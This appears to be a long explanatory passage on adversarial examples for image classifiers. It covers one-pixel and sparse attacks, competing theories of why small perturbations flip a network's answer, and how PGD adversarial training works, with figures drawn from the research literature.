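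Targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong answer, were much harder. They succeeded 17 to 23 percent of the time on the Kaggle images and 4 to 6 percent on the original ones. Success also depended on the pair of classes. For example, the attack could often make a network label a cat as a dog but hardly ever as a car.

The random search indicates how common vulnerable pixels are. Each attempt changes one random pixel to a random colour, without using the results of earlier attempts. This fooled two of the networks on more than 40 percent of the Kaggle images, so many of those images must have had plenty of vulnerable pixels. On VGG16 the random search succeeded on only 15.6 percent, and the evolutionary search improved on it by much more than on the other two networks. The paper is unclear about how many attempts the random search made, giving 100 per image in one place and 80,000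 evaluations in another. If the lower figure is correct, vulnerable pixels must be more common than the higher figure would imply.

On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised untargeted success to 86.5 percent, while changing five gave 86.3 percent. A perfect search would do at least as well with five pixels as with three on the same network and images, because it could leave two of the five unchanged. The paper's text places both tests on the All Convolutional Network, but a table caption assigns the five-pixel test to Network in Network. Either the networks differed or the search failed to take advantage of the extra pixels.

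On ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with images of 227 by 227 pixels, where one pixel is about 0.002 percent of the image. They succeeded on 16 percent of 150 images, though with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 23 percent. The average confidence in the wrong answers was also low; the paper reports it as 22.9 percent in the results table and 5.5 percent in the text. The search only lowered the probability of the true class, so the winning class needed only a slight lead over the remaining 998.

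A one-pixel change is also more noticeable than it sounds. In the CIFAR-10 attacks, the pixel's colour values changed by an average of 123 to 145 levels out of 255, and the researchers acknowledge in their follow-up that a single pixel altered so strongly is hard to hide. They therefore spread the change over five pixels and penalised large changes. Average changes of 15 to 23 levels were then enough to alter the network's answer on 56 to 78 percent of CIFAR-10 images. This figure again includes images that the network had misclassified before the attack.

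### How one pixel's effect spreads

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the effect of a changed pixel through ResNet, a very deep convolutional network. Each layer of such a network applies a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map. The researchers ran the original and altered images through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. For each position in a layer, they recorded the largest difference across all the filters. The resulting propagation map shows where the changed pixel affects that layer and how strongly.

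In a typical successful attack, the effect began as a small spot and widened with depth. By the last layer, it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the feature map, with differences close to the largest values in the original maps. Some widening is inevitable. If each value depends on a 3 by 3 window in the layer below, one pixel can affect a 3 by 3 area in the first layer and a 5 by 5 area in the second. But the network's design does not require the effect to stay strong as it spreads.

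Changing a pixel could have a strong effect in the last layer without changing the network's answer. In one failed attack the effect faded almost to nothing, but in another it spread at least as strongly as in the successful case, and the network's confidence in the right class only fell from 99 to 52 percent. In a third, the effect also spread widely, but confidence fell by only one percentage point. Vargas and Su averaged the maps over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and found that the two groups looked much alike, except that the successful pixels tended to be nearer the centre of the image. Propagation maps therefore show how one pixel can affect the whole network, but they don't explain why only some pixels change the answer.

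The researchers also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They took every successful attack on a correctly classified image from a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and applied the same colour change at a different position in the image.

| Test | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of images fooled | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at one of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |

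Moving a successful attack to a neighbouring pixel worked about seven to ten times as often as moving it to a random one, but it still failed about two times in three. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small regions of the image that feed the same values in the network, rather than in individual pixels. The results support a weakness shared by nearby pixels, but the failure rate is too high to call the neighbours "equally vulnerable", as the researchers do.

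### Better searches

A later paper, *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, introduces OPPSLA, which speeds up the search by writing a small program to attack a given network. The program's conditions depend on the image's pixels and the network's output. These programs often need about a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks. They also work on other networks, whereas earlier one-pixel attacks start from scratch each time.

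When differential evolution can change more than one pixel, it misses many successful attacks. Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) reran it in *Pixle* with five pixels and about 5,100 queries per image. It fooled a ResNet-18 on 64.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 47.7 percent of ImageNet images. Newer attacks that also change five pixels leave a similar network classifying only about 6 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

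*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) treats these newer attacks as variations on one procedure. The attack proposes a change to its current set of k pixels and their colours, then accepts or rejects it.

Sparse-RS, short for sparse random search, is a black-box attack that starts from k random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for others chosen at random, gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, and keeps the swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. Many of its queries test pixels that don't help the attack.

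Sparse PGD, or sPGD, is a white-box attack that adapts projected gradient descent to changing only a few pixels. Gradient steps can't gradually adjust a yes-or-no choice about whether to change each pixel, so sparse PGD replaces that choice with a continuous score and takes gradient steps on both the scores and the colours. If it stops making progress, it draws a new set of pixels. It accepts every step, so nothing stops it from following a misleading gradient.

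The gradient often is misleading here, because it describes the effect of a small change and a full change of colour is not small. Let g be the gradient of the margin for one pixel, v the change to its colour, and Δm the true change in the margin. The gradient's prediction is g · v, and the paper proves that

|Δm − g · v| ≤ λC/2

C is the number of colour channels, usually three, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. If λ is large, the error can exceed the prediction. Measurements taken partway through a search support this. The correlation between predicted and true changes was −0.09 on a CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on an ImageNet network, both ordinarily trained, so the size of the prediction was not useful on either.

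Gradient-guided random search (GRS), the paper's own attack, uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try swapping into and out of the set. It is more likely to try adding pixels with a high predicted effect, but this preference is loose because those predictions are poor. It is also more likely to try removing pixels that seem to contribute little, and here it follows the gradient more closely because the gradient is often more reliable for pixels already in the set. Each new pixel gets the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient. The attack then runs the altered image through the network and keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. It does not try adding the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap or is running out of untried pixels.

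The paper uses a simplified model to show why the acceptance rule matters so much. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least 10 of them to be useful. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every step, each set it tries has at most about a one in 70 million chance of success. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. The effect was in the same direction on real networks. When GRS could change five pixels per image on CIFAR-10, it left 6.0 percent of images correctly classified, compared with 17.5 percent when it accepted every proposal.

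The next table gives the tested robust accuracy of two ordinarily trained networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries per image.

| Dataset | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Both combined | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 27.6% | 22.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
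| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The Sparse PGD column gives the better of two versions, and the combined column counts an image as broken if either version or Sparse-RS breaks it. The GRS figures for three and eight pixels come from an earlier version of the attack, which performs about equally well on CIFAR-10.

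Changing ten pixels, about 1 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, is enough to defeat the network almost completely. Changing 100 pixels in an ImageNet image has nearly the same effect. ImageNet images are larger, so those 100 pixels are only 0.2 percent of the picture.

On these two networks, the main advantage of GRS is speed. With five pixels on CIFAR-10, it takes 138 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 seconds for the combined attacks. It also succeeds on some images where the other attacks fail, so adding it to the combination lowers the five-pixel figure from 5.7 to 5.0 percent. The attacks differ much more on networks trained to resist few-pixel changes.

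### Newer and specialised networks

The evidence on one-pixel attacks comes mostly from older networks and small images. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, a systematic review of 32 studies published up to February 2026, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) found virtually no standardised tests on vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them together, or on the image-reading parts of models such as CLIP. They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether newer designs are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks. Only four of the studies used a highly diverse set of images, and only two came with complete code.

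The review includes some specialised systems. In one study, a one-pixel attack made a breast-cancer classifier mistake dividing cells for normal tissue 91 percent of the time, and its confidence in the right answer fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Making it mistake normal tissue for dividing cells was harder. These results are hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 figures because the tasks, networks and search settings differ.

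Botocan and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using differential evolution to alter 4, 9 or 16 pixels. They attacked CLIP, three other models that match images with text, and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN, using 100 correctly classified images per model. With 16 scattered pixels, the attack made CLIP choose a particular wrong label for 68 percent of the images. The rate stayed below 45 percent for ResNet-50 and reached about 25 percent for VAN.

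The arrangement of the pixels also mattered. Scattered pixels generally worked best against the models built on vision transformers, perhaps because they disturb more of the patches into which these models divide an image. ALIGN, an image-text model built on a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to a square block of adjacent pixels. A 4 by 4 block, less than 0.02 percent of the image, changed its answer 99 percent of the time. Even blocks with random colours and positions did so 85 percent of the time.

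Botocan and colleagues suspect that the way image-text models are trained makes them more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers. Their test cannot rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the image-text models had no specific training on the ImageNet classes. These models were right on only 32 to 70 percent of clean images, compared with about 80 percent for the two classifiers, and even their correct answers probably had smaller margins. The attack also altered images after the software had resized them for the model. Someone who uploads a picture controls only the original, and resizing can blend a changed pixel into its neighbours before the model receives it.

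## Why small changes can flip a network's answer

Attackers can make adversarial examples for almost any network with ordinary training, but as of March 2026 there was still no consensus on why these examples exist (*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, 2026). The main proposed causes are the near-linear arithmetic of networks, fragile patterns in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training method, and the way networks pack information into their neurons. The cause matters for defence because better training would address some of these but might not address others.

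### Many small effects adding up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. As in the worked example above, thousands of faint changes to the input can add up to a large change in a weighted sum when they all push it the same way. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. One common part is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

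The main evidence for the linear account is that a single step along the gradient fools most networks, which would be surprising if their scores curved sharply. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack. The fast gradient sign method still fooled these networks on 86 to 90 percent of test digits, compared with 89 percent without the noise training. This result fits too, because random changes mostly cancel out and training on them does little to protect against changes aligned with the gradient.

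One objection, raised in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), is that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. Suppose the earlier linear example, with 3,072 values and weights of 0.01, has to tell bright images from dark ones. If a bright image has an average value of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the margin is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.2, or about 6.1. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 can lower that margin by only 0.96. Having more input values increases the margin as well as the total effect of the attacker's changes.

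A linear classifier is therefore fragile only if the contributions from the image itself largely cancel and leave a small margin. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires the margin to be much smaller than the length of the weight vector. The margin divided by that length is the l2 distance to the nearest error. With a margin of 0.5 and a weight vector of length 0.55, that distance is about 0.9, while a plain mid-grey image of this size has an l2 length of about 28.

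A second objection to the linear explanation is that networks are only piecewise linear. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial example crosses more of these regions than a path in a random direction, and concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because the attack can cross many regions as long as the slope keeps roughly the same direction along the way. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a single step did about three quarters as much damage as twenty smaller ones, so the linear approximation was imperfect but captured most of the effect.

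The explanation works much less well for one-pixel attacks. To overturn a margin of 0.5 in the linear example, the pixel's three weights would have to average about 0.17, or 17 times the typical weight. Such large weights would be unnecessary if the margin were tiny, but the linear explanation doesn't predict either condition.

### Useful but fragile features

If a network's weights pick up faint patterns, those patterns must have helped it during training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst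 permitted change to each image, and non-robust otherwise.

A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that every cat photograph contains a checkerboard pattern of strength 0.01, every dog photograph contains the reverse pattern, and the rest of the image varies randomly by about 0.2 per value. People could not see the pattern, but averaging over 3,072 values shrinks the random part to about 0.0036, so a classifier that measures only the pattern is right 99.7 percent of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can reverse the pattern. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not discourage the network from using such a pattern.

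Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building two training sets. For the robust one, they used an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original, then gave the adjusted image the original's label. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way was accurate on the normal test set and also resisted attacks considerably, though less well than the adversarially trained network. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

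"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" built its non-robust training set by choosing a wrong class for each image, adding a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and labelling the image with it. To a person, the images simply look mislabelled, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog". The paper then trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

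| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, same wrong class for every image of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every cat in the training set is labelled "dog", a network that learns the visible shape of a cat will get real cats wrong. A network that does better than chance must have learned from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

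The result could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data would pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set in which each class had a fixed wrong label. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from the original network.

The published replies narrow the claim but do not overturn it. Gabriel Goh showed that the perturbations also carry a little robust information, which accounts for some of the accuracy in the random-label version. It cannot account for the accuracy in the fixed-label version, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them cannot learn to classify real images. *Adversarial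 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist. Their experiments therefore show that fragile features are enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports these features in medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that they help only in supervised training, where each example has a label. The same paper identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to fragile features that mislead the standard networks even without an attacker.

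### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Another group of explanations relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, regardless of which features a network has learned. In many such spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that takes up a large enough share of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it formally. If the images a network misclassifies take up such a share, nearly every image is close to one of them.

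In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave a ReLU network the simple task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without an error. The researchers then ran a version of PGD that keeps the point on its sphere, so that the right answer cannot change. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

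For this dataset, the error rate alone limits how far away the errors can be. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a random point's coordinate along any axis is typically about 1/√n, so almost the whole surface lies near the equator. Suppose a network gets 1 percent of the inner sphere wrong. Its errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, however, a cap covering 1 percent of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10, and the average distance to an error is also only about 0.10. The general limit is approximately

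Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Doubling the distance in this example would mean cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They assume that the classifier gives every possible image a label and assigns the class in question to no more than half of them. For an l2 budget of ε, the share of that class that is either misclassified already or open to attack is at least

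1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, relative to the density of images spread evenly over the whole space. For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and the formula gives 99.97 percent at a budget of 1. That budget is small compared with the distance between two random images of CIFAR-10 size, which is about 23.

Real classes are far from evenly spread. If just 12 of the 3,072 values stayed in one half of their range in every image of a class, U would be at least 4,096. At a budget of 1, the formula would give a negative number, which is no guarantee. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and images probably lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them, so the true U must be enormous. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding faint noise to every image would give such a surface some thickness, and the theorem would apply again,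 but the thickened class would still be highly concentrated.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class, so it guarantees nothing. For an attacker who may change k of n values by any amount, the corresponding guarantee is 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). This is negative for a one-pixel change, and even with U at 1, it becomes positive for an image of 3,072 values only when the attacker may change at least 47 of them.

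Dimension also matters less than it first appears. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness if the perturbation budget is scaled to match. Ordinary networks were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which points to a weakness in training. CIFAR-10 images have almost the same number of values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the photographs' greater complexity.

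Human vision is strong evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers any way of labelling images, including a person's. If its conditions held for photographs at small budgets, a faint alteration would change people's minds about most pictures. It doesn't, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people easily read digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues also found that their limit does not carry over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of digits at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry therefore allowed errors about five times farther away than the network's. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also say it is unclear whether the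 theorems apply to real images, and they offer a method for measuring how concentrated a dataset is.

The adversarial points in the sphere experiment lie on the same surface as the data. They are a counterexample to the related idea that networks are reliable on the thin surface where natural images lie but unpredictable away from it, because training never covers the rest of the space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites a similar finding by Stutz and colleagues. It proposes that the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions, and that robustness requires reducing that number.

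### What ordinary training leads to

Even when a robust classifier exists, training can move a network away from it. Gilmer and colleagues started a small network at settings that classified every point on both spheres correctly, then continued training with the usual loss. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within about 1,000 steps. Rare errors hardly affect an average, so a network can lower its loss on typical points while its worst-case performance declines.

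Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that small changes can flip a trained network's answer even when a robust network exists for the same data. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, two classes, and training points nearly at right angles to one another, as random points in high dimensions are. They construct a robust network by giving each training point its own neuron, with a threshold that makes it output zero for all the other points. Changing the answer at a training point then takes an l2 perturbation proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. The training points are about √(2d) apart, so no network could do much better.

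Training leads to a different solution. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once such a network fits its training data, its weights approach a solution that satisfies the standard conditions for fitting every point by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Small weights don't necessarily make the network robust, because sharing a few neurons among many points usually needs less weight than giving each point its own.

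Vardi and colleagues prove that all networks of this kind share a weak direction, which is the sum of the training points in one class minus the sum of those in the other. With m training points in d dimensions, a perturbation of size proportional to √(d/m) along this direction changes the network's answer at every training point. If m grows in proportion to d, this perturbation stays the same size as d grows, while the robust network withstands perturbations that grow with √d.

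This direction depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation works on any network that training might produce. Universal perturbations and transfer therefore both follow from the theorem, which holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights.

But the theorem's assumptions are restrictive. For CIFAR-sized inputs exactly at right angles to each other, it allows at most 1,024 training points, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images that are not close to being at right angles. In the paper's experiments, the same perturbation also worked on datasets with many more examples than input dimensions, but those networks also had only one hidden layer.

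Later theorems relax some of the conditions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove that, for clustered data, gradient flow leads to networks that are accurate on new data but vulnerable, even though robust networks exist. *Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies a mechanism for this vulnerability in similar networks. Gradient descent averages the features of a class instead of learning them separately. Labels that distinguish the clusters within a class can counteract this.

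### How large a smooth network must be

A robust network also has to be large enough. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a function's output can change with its input. If the margin is 0.5 and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of l2 distance, no perturbation shorter than 5 can change the answer.

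Fitting n training examples takes roughly n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is again the number of input values. Ignoring constants, fitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images smoothly would take on the order of 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. The proof assumes noisy labels and data with a concentration property like the one behind the geometric theorems. If photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, fewer parameters should be enough.

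Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the concentration condition. For two-layer networks with p parameters and weights that are not too large, they prove a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that grows with √(n/p). For functions of any kind that fit the data, their limit rules out smoothness only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with d, and no image dataset is close to that large. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a further extension from squared error to common classification losses.

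These laws give the minimum size for a smooth network, but a network larger than that is not necessarily smooth. Vardi and colleagues' result holds at any width, and Frei and colleagues' result includes networks with far more parameters than necessary. Together, the theorems suggest that a large network makes a smooth solution possible, but ordinary training may not find it.

### Features that share neurons

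A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be at right angles in d dimensions, so some features must overlap. Networks can usually tolerate this because few features are active in any one natural image. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading feature j from the layer gives

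aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the reading of feature j, but the total, called interference, is 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. As the features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. With one type of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both.

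Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features, on ImageNet versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less overlap between features. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. But they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and test whether its robustness changed.

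Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, narrowed the layer just before the output. In a simple artificial task, they calculated the best attack in advance from the overlaps between classes, and PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5 to 98 percent as the data led the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

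On vision transformers, the agreement was good only under strong compression. With CIFAR-10's ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes' scores with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's clean accuracy was only 59 percent. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, raised the correlation again without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and the low correlation in the more accurate networks supports their caution. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that a formula for exploiting interference does not prove that interference causes the weakness.

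The strongest evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). If the idea were right, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated the number of features in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that adversarial training sometimes increased that number while making the network more robust. The number rose on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

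*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to fragile features. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it discard exactly the 70 weak ones. With the rarest features tested, ordinary training discarded none. The connection is plausible, but the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack could easily swamp the weak features, which were the ones counted as non-robust.

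### What the explanations predict about training

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the same process. Data contain fragile patterns that help with classification, nothing in ordinary training discourages networks from using them, and nearly linear layers add up many small changes to them. Superposition also lets an attacker change one feature by disturbing others. The checkerboard case illustrates both a fragile feature and the linear effect.

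The claim that every classifier must be vulnerable holds for evenly spread data, but extending it to small perturbations of photographs conflicts with human vision. Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data and the attacker's choice of distance measure, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network represents it.

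| Explanation | Can training remove the problem? |
|---|---|
| Near-linear behaviour | Possibly. Deep networks can represent functions that stay flat around each training image, but the training method has to aim for this. |
| Fragile features | Yes, if training penalises their use. This may cost clean accuracy, because the features are informative. |
| High-dimensional geometry | Not where the theorems apply, except on the spheres by making errors extremely rare. Whether they apply to photographs at small budgets is doubtful. |
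| Bias of ordinary training | Not by using more neurons alone. A different loss or more detailed labels might work, since robust networks exist. |
| Minimum size for smoothness | Only if the network has enough parameters. |
| Superposition | Partly, by discarding features or reducing their overlap. A network with spare capacity may not have to give up features. |

The evidence for fragile features is the strongest, because the relabelling experiment used real photographs and standard networks. The theorems about training are rigorous but cover much simpler networks, and superposition has been tested directly mostly in toy models or unusually compressed ones. These accounts all deal mainly with small changes spread across an image, and none yet explains why particular single pixels have so much influence.

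## How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, a network is attacked throughout its training and trained to classify the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and stated exactly what the training should minimise. Their version became the standard defence.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

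minimise over θ: average over images (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is called the min-max objective, and problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in 1939 and 1945. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the section on attacks, with the weights fixed, and the outer minimisation trains the network.

With cross-entropy, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class, so a loss below 0.69 means a probability above one half. If the maximum loss over all perturbations within the budget is below 0.69 for a training image, that image has no adversarial example within the budget. But training does not compute the true maximum, because PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss and may miss a worse one.

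### Why the worst input gives the training direction

To lower the worst-case loss, training needs to know how it changes with the weights. This looks difficult, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, removes the difficulty. If δ* is the only worst perturbation at the current weights, then

gradient of the maximum loss = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

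A tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and such a small shift near the maximum barely increases the loss. Training can therefore treat the attacked image as an ordinary training image.

The theorem requires the loss to vary smoothly with the weights. This is not quite true of ReLU networks, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands on the points where smoothness fails. The theorem also requires δ* to be the true worst case, whereas PGD may stop at a lower local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that this maximum is still the worst case within some smaller part of the allowed set, so the training step makes progress against that particular adversarial example. This does not ensure that the worst-case loss over the full set falls. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a perturbation that is not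 the worst case can give a gradient of zero, which stops training even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

Mądry and colleagues also wrongly claimed that when several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. As a simple illustration, suppose the loss is a + 2b under perturbation P and a − 2b under perturbation Q, where a and b are weights and b is currently 0, so the two losses are equal. The gradient under P is (1, 2), so a step against it with step size 0.1 lowers a by 0.1 and b by 0.2. The loss under P falls by 0.5, but the loss under Q rises by 0.3, and so does the worst-case loss. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by proportionally less. Lowering a alone would have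 reduced both losses.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a way to choose a better direction, but they concede that PGD training still works better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common component that rescales the values inside a network), and that current theory cannot explain why. The case for using these gradients is therefore mainly experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the method works well in tests, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

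### The algorithm and its cost

The usual settings have hardly changed. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The weights stay fixed during the attack.
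3. Compute the average loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and take one step downhill.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch, until the network has seen the whole training set 100 times.

Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attacks have to be recomputed after each update because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several random restarts per batch, since each image gets a new starting point the next time it appears in training.

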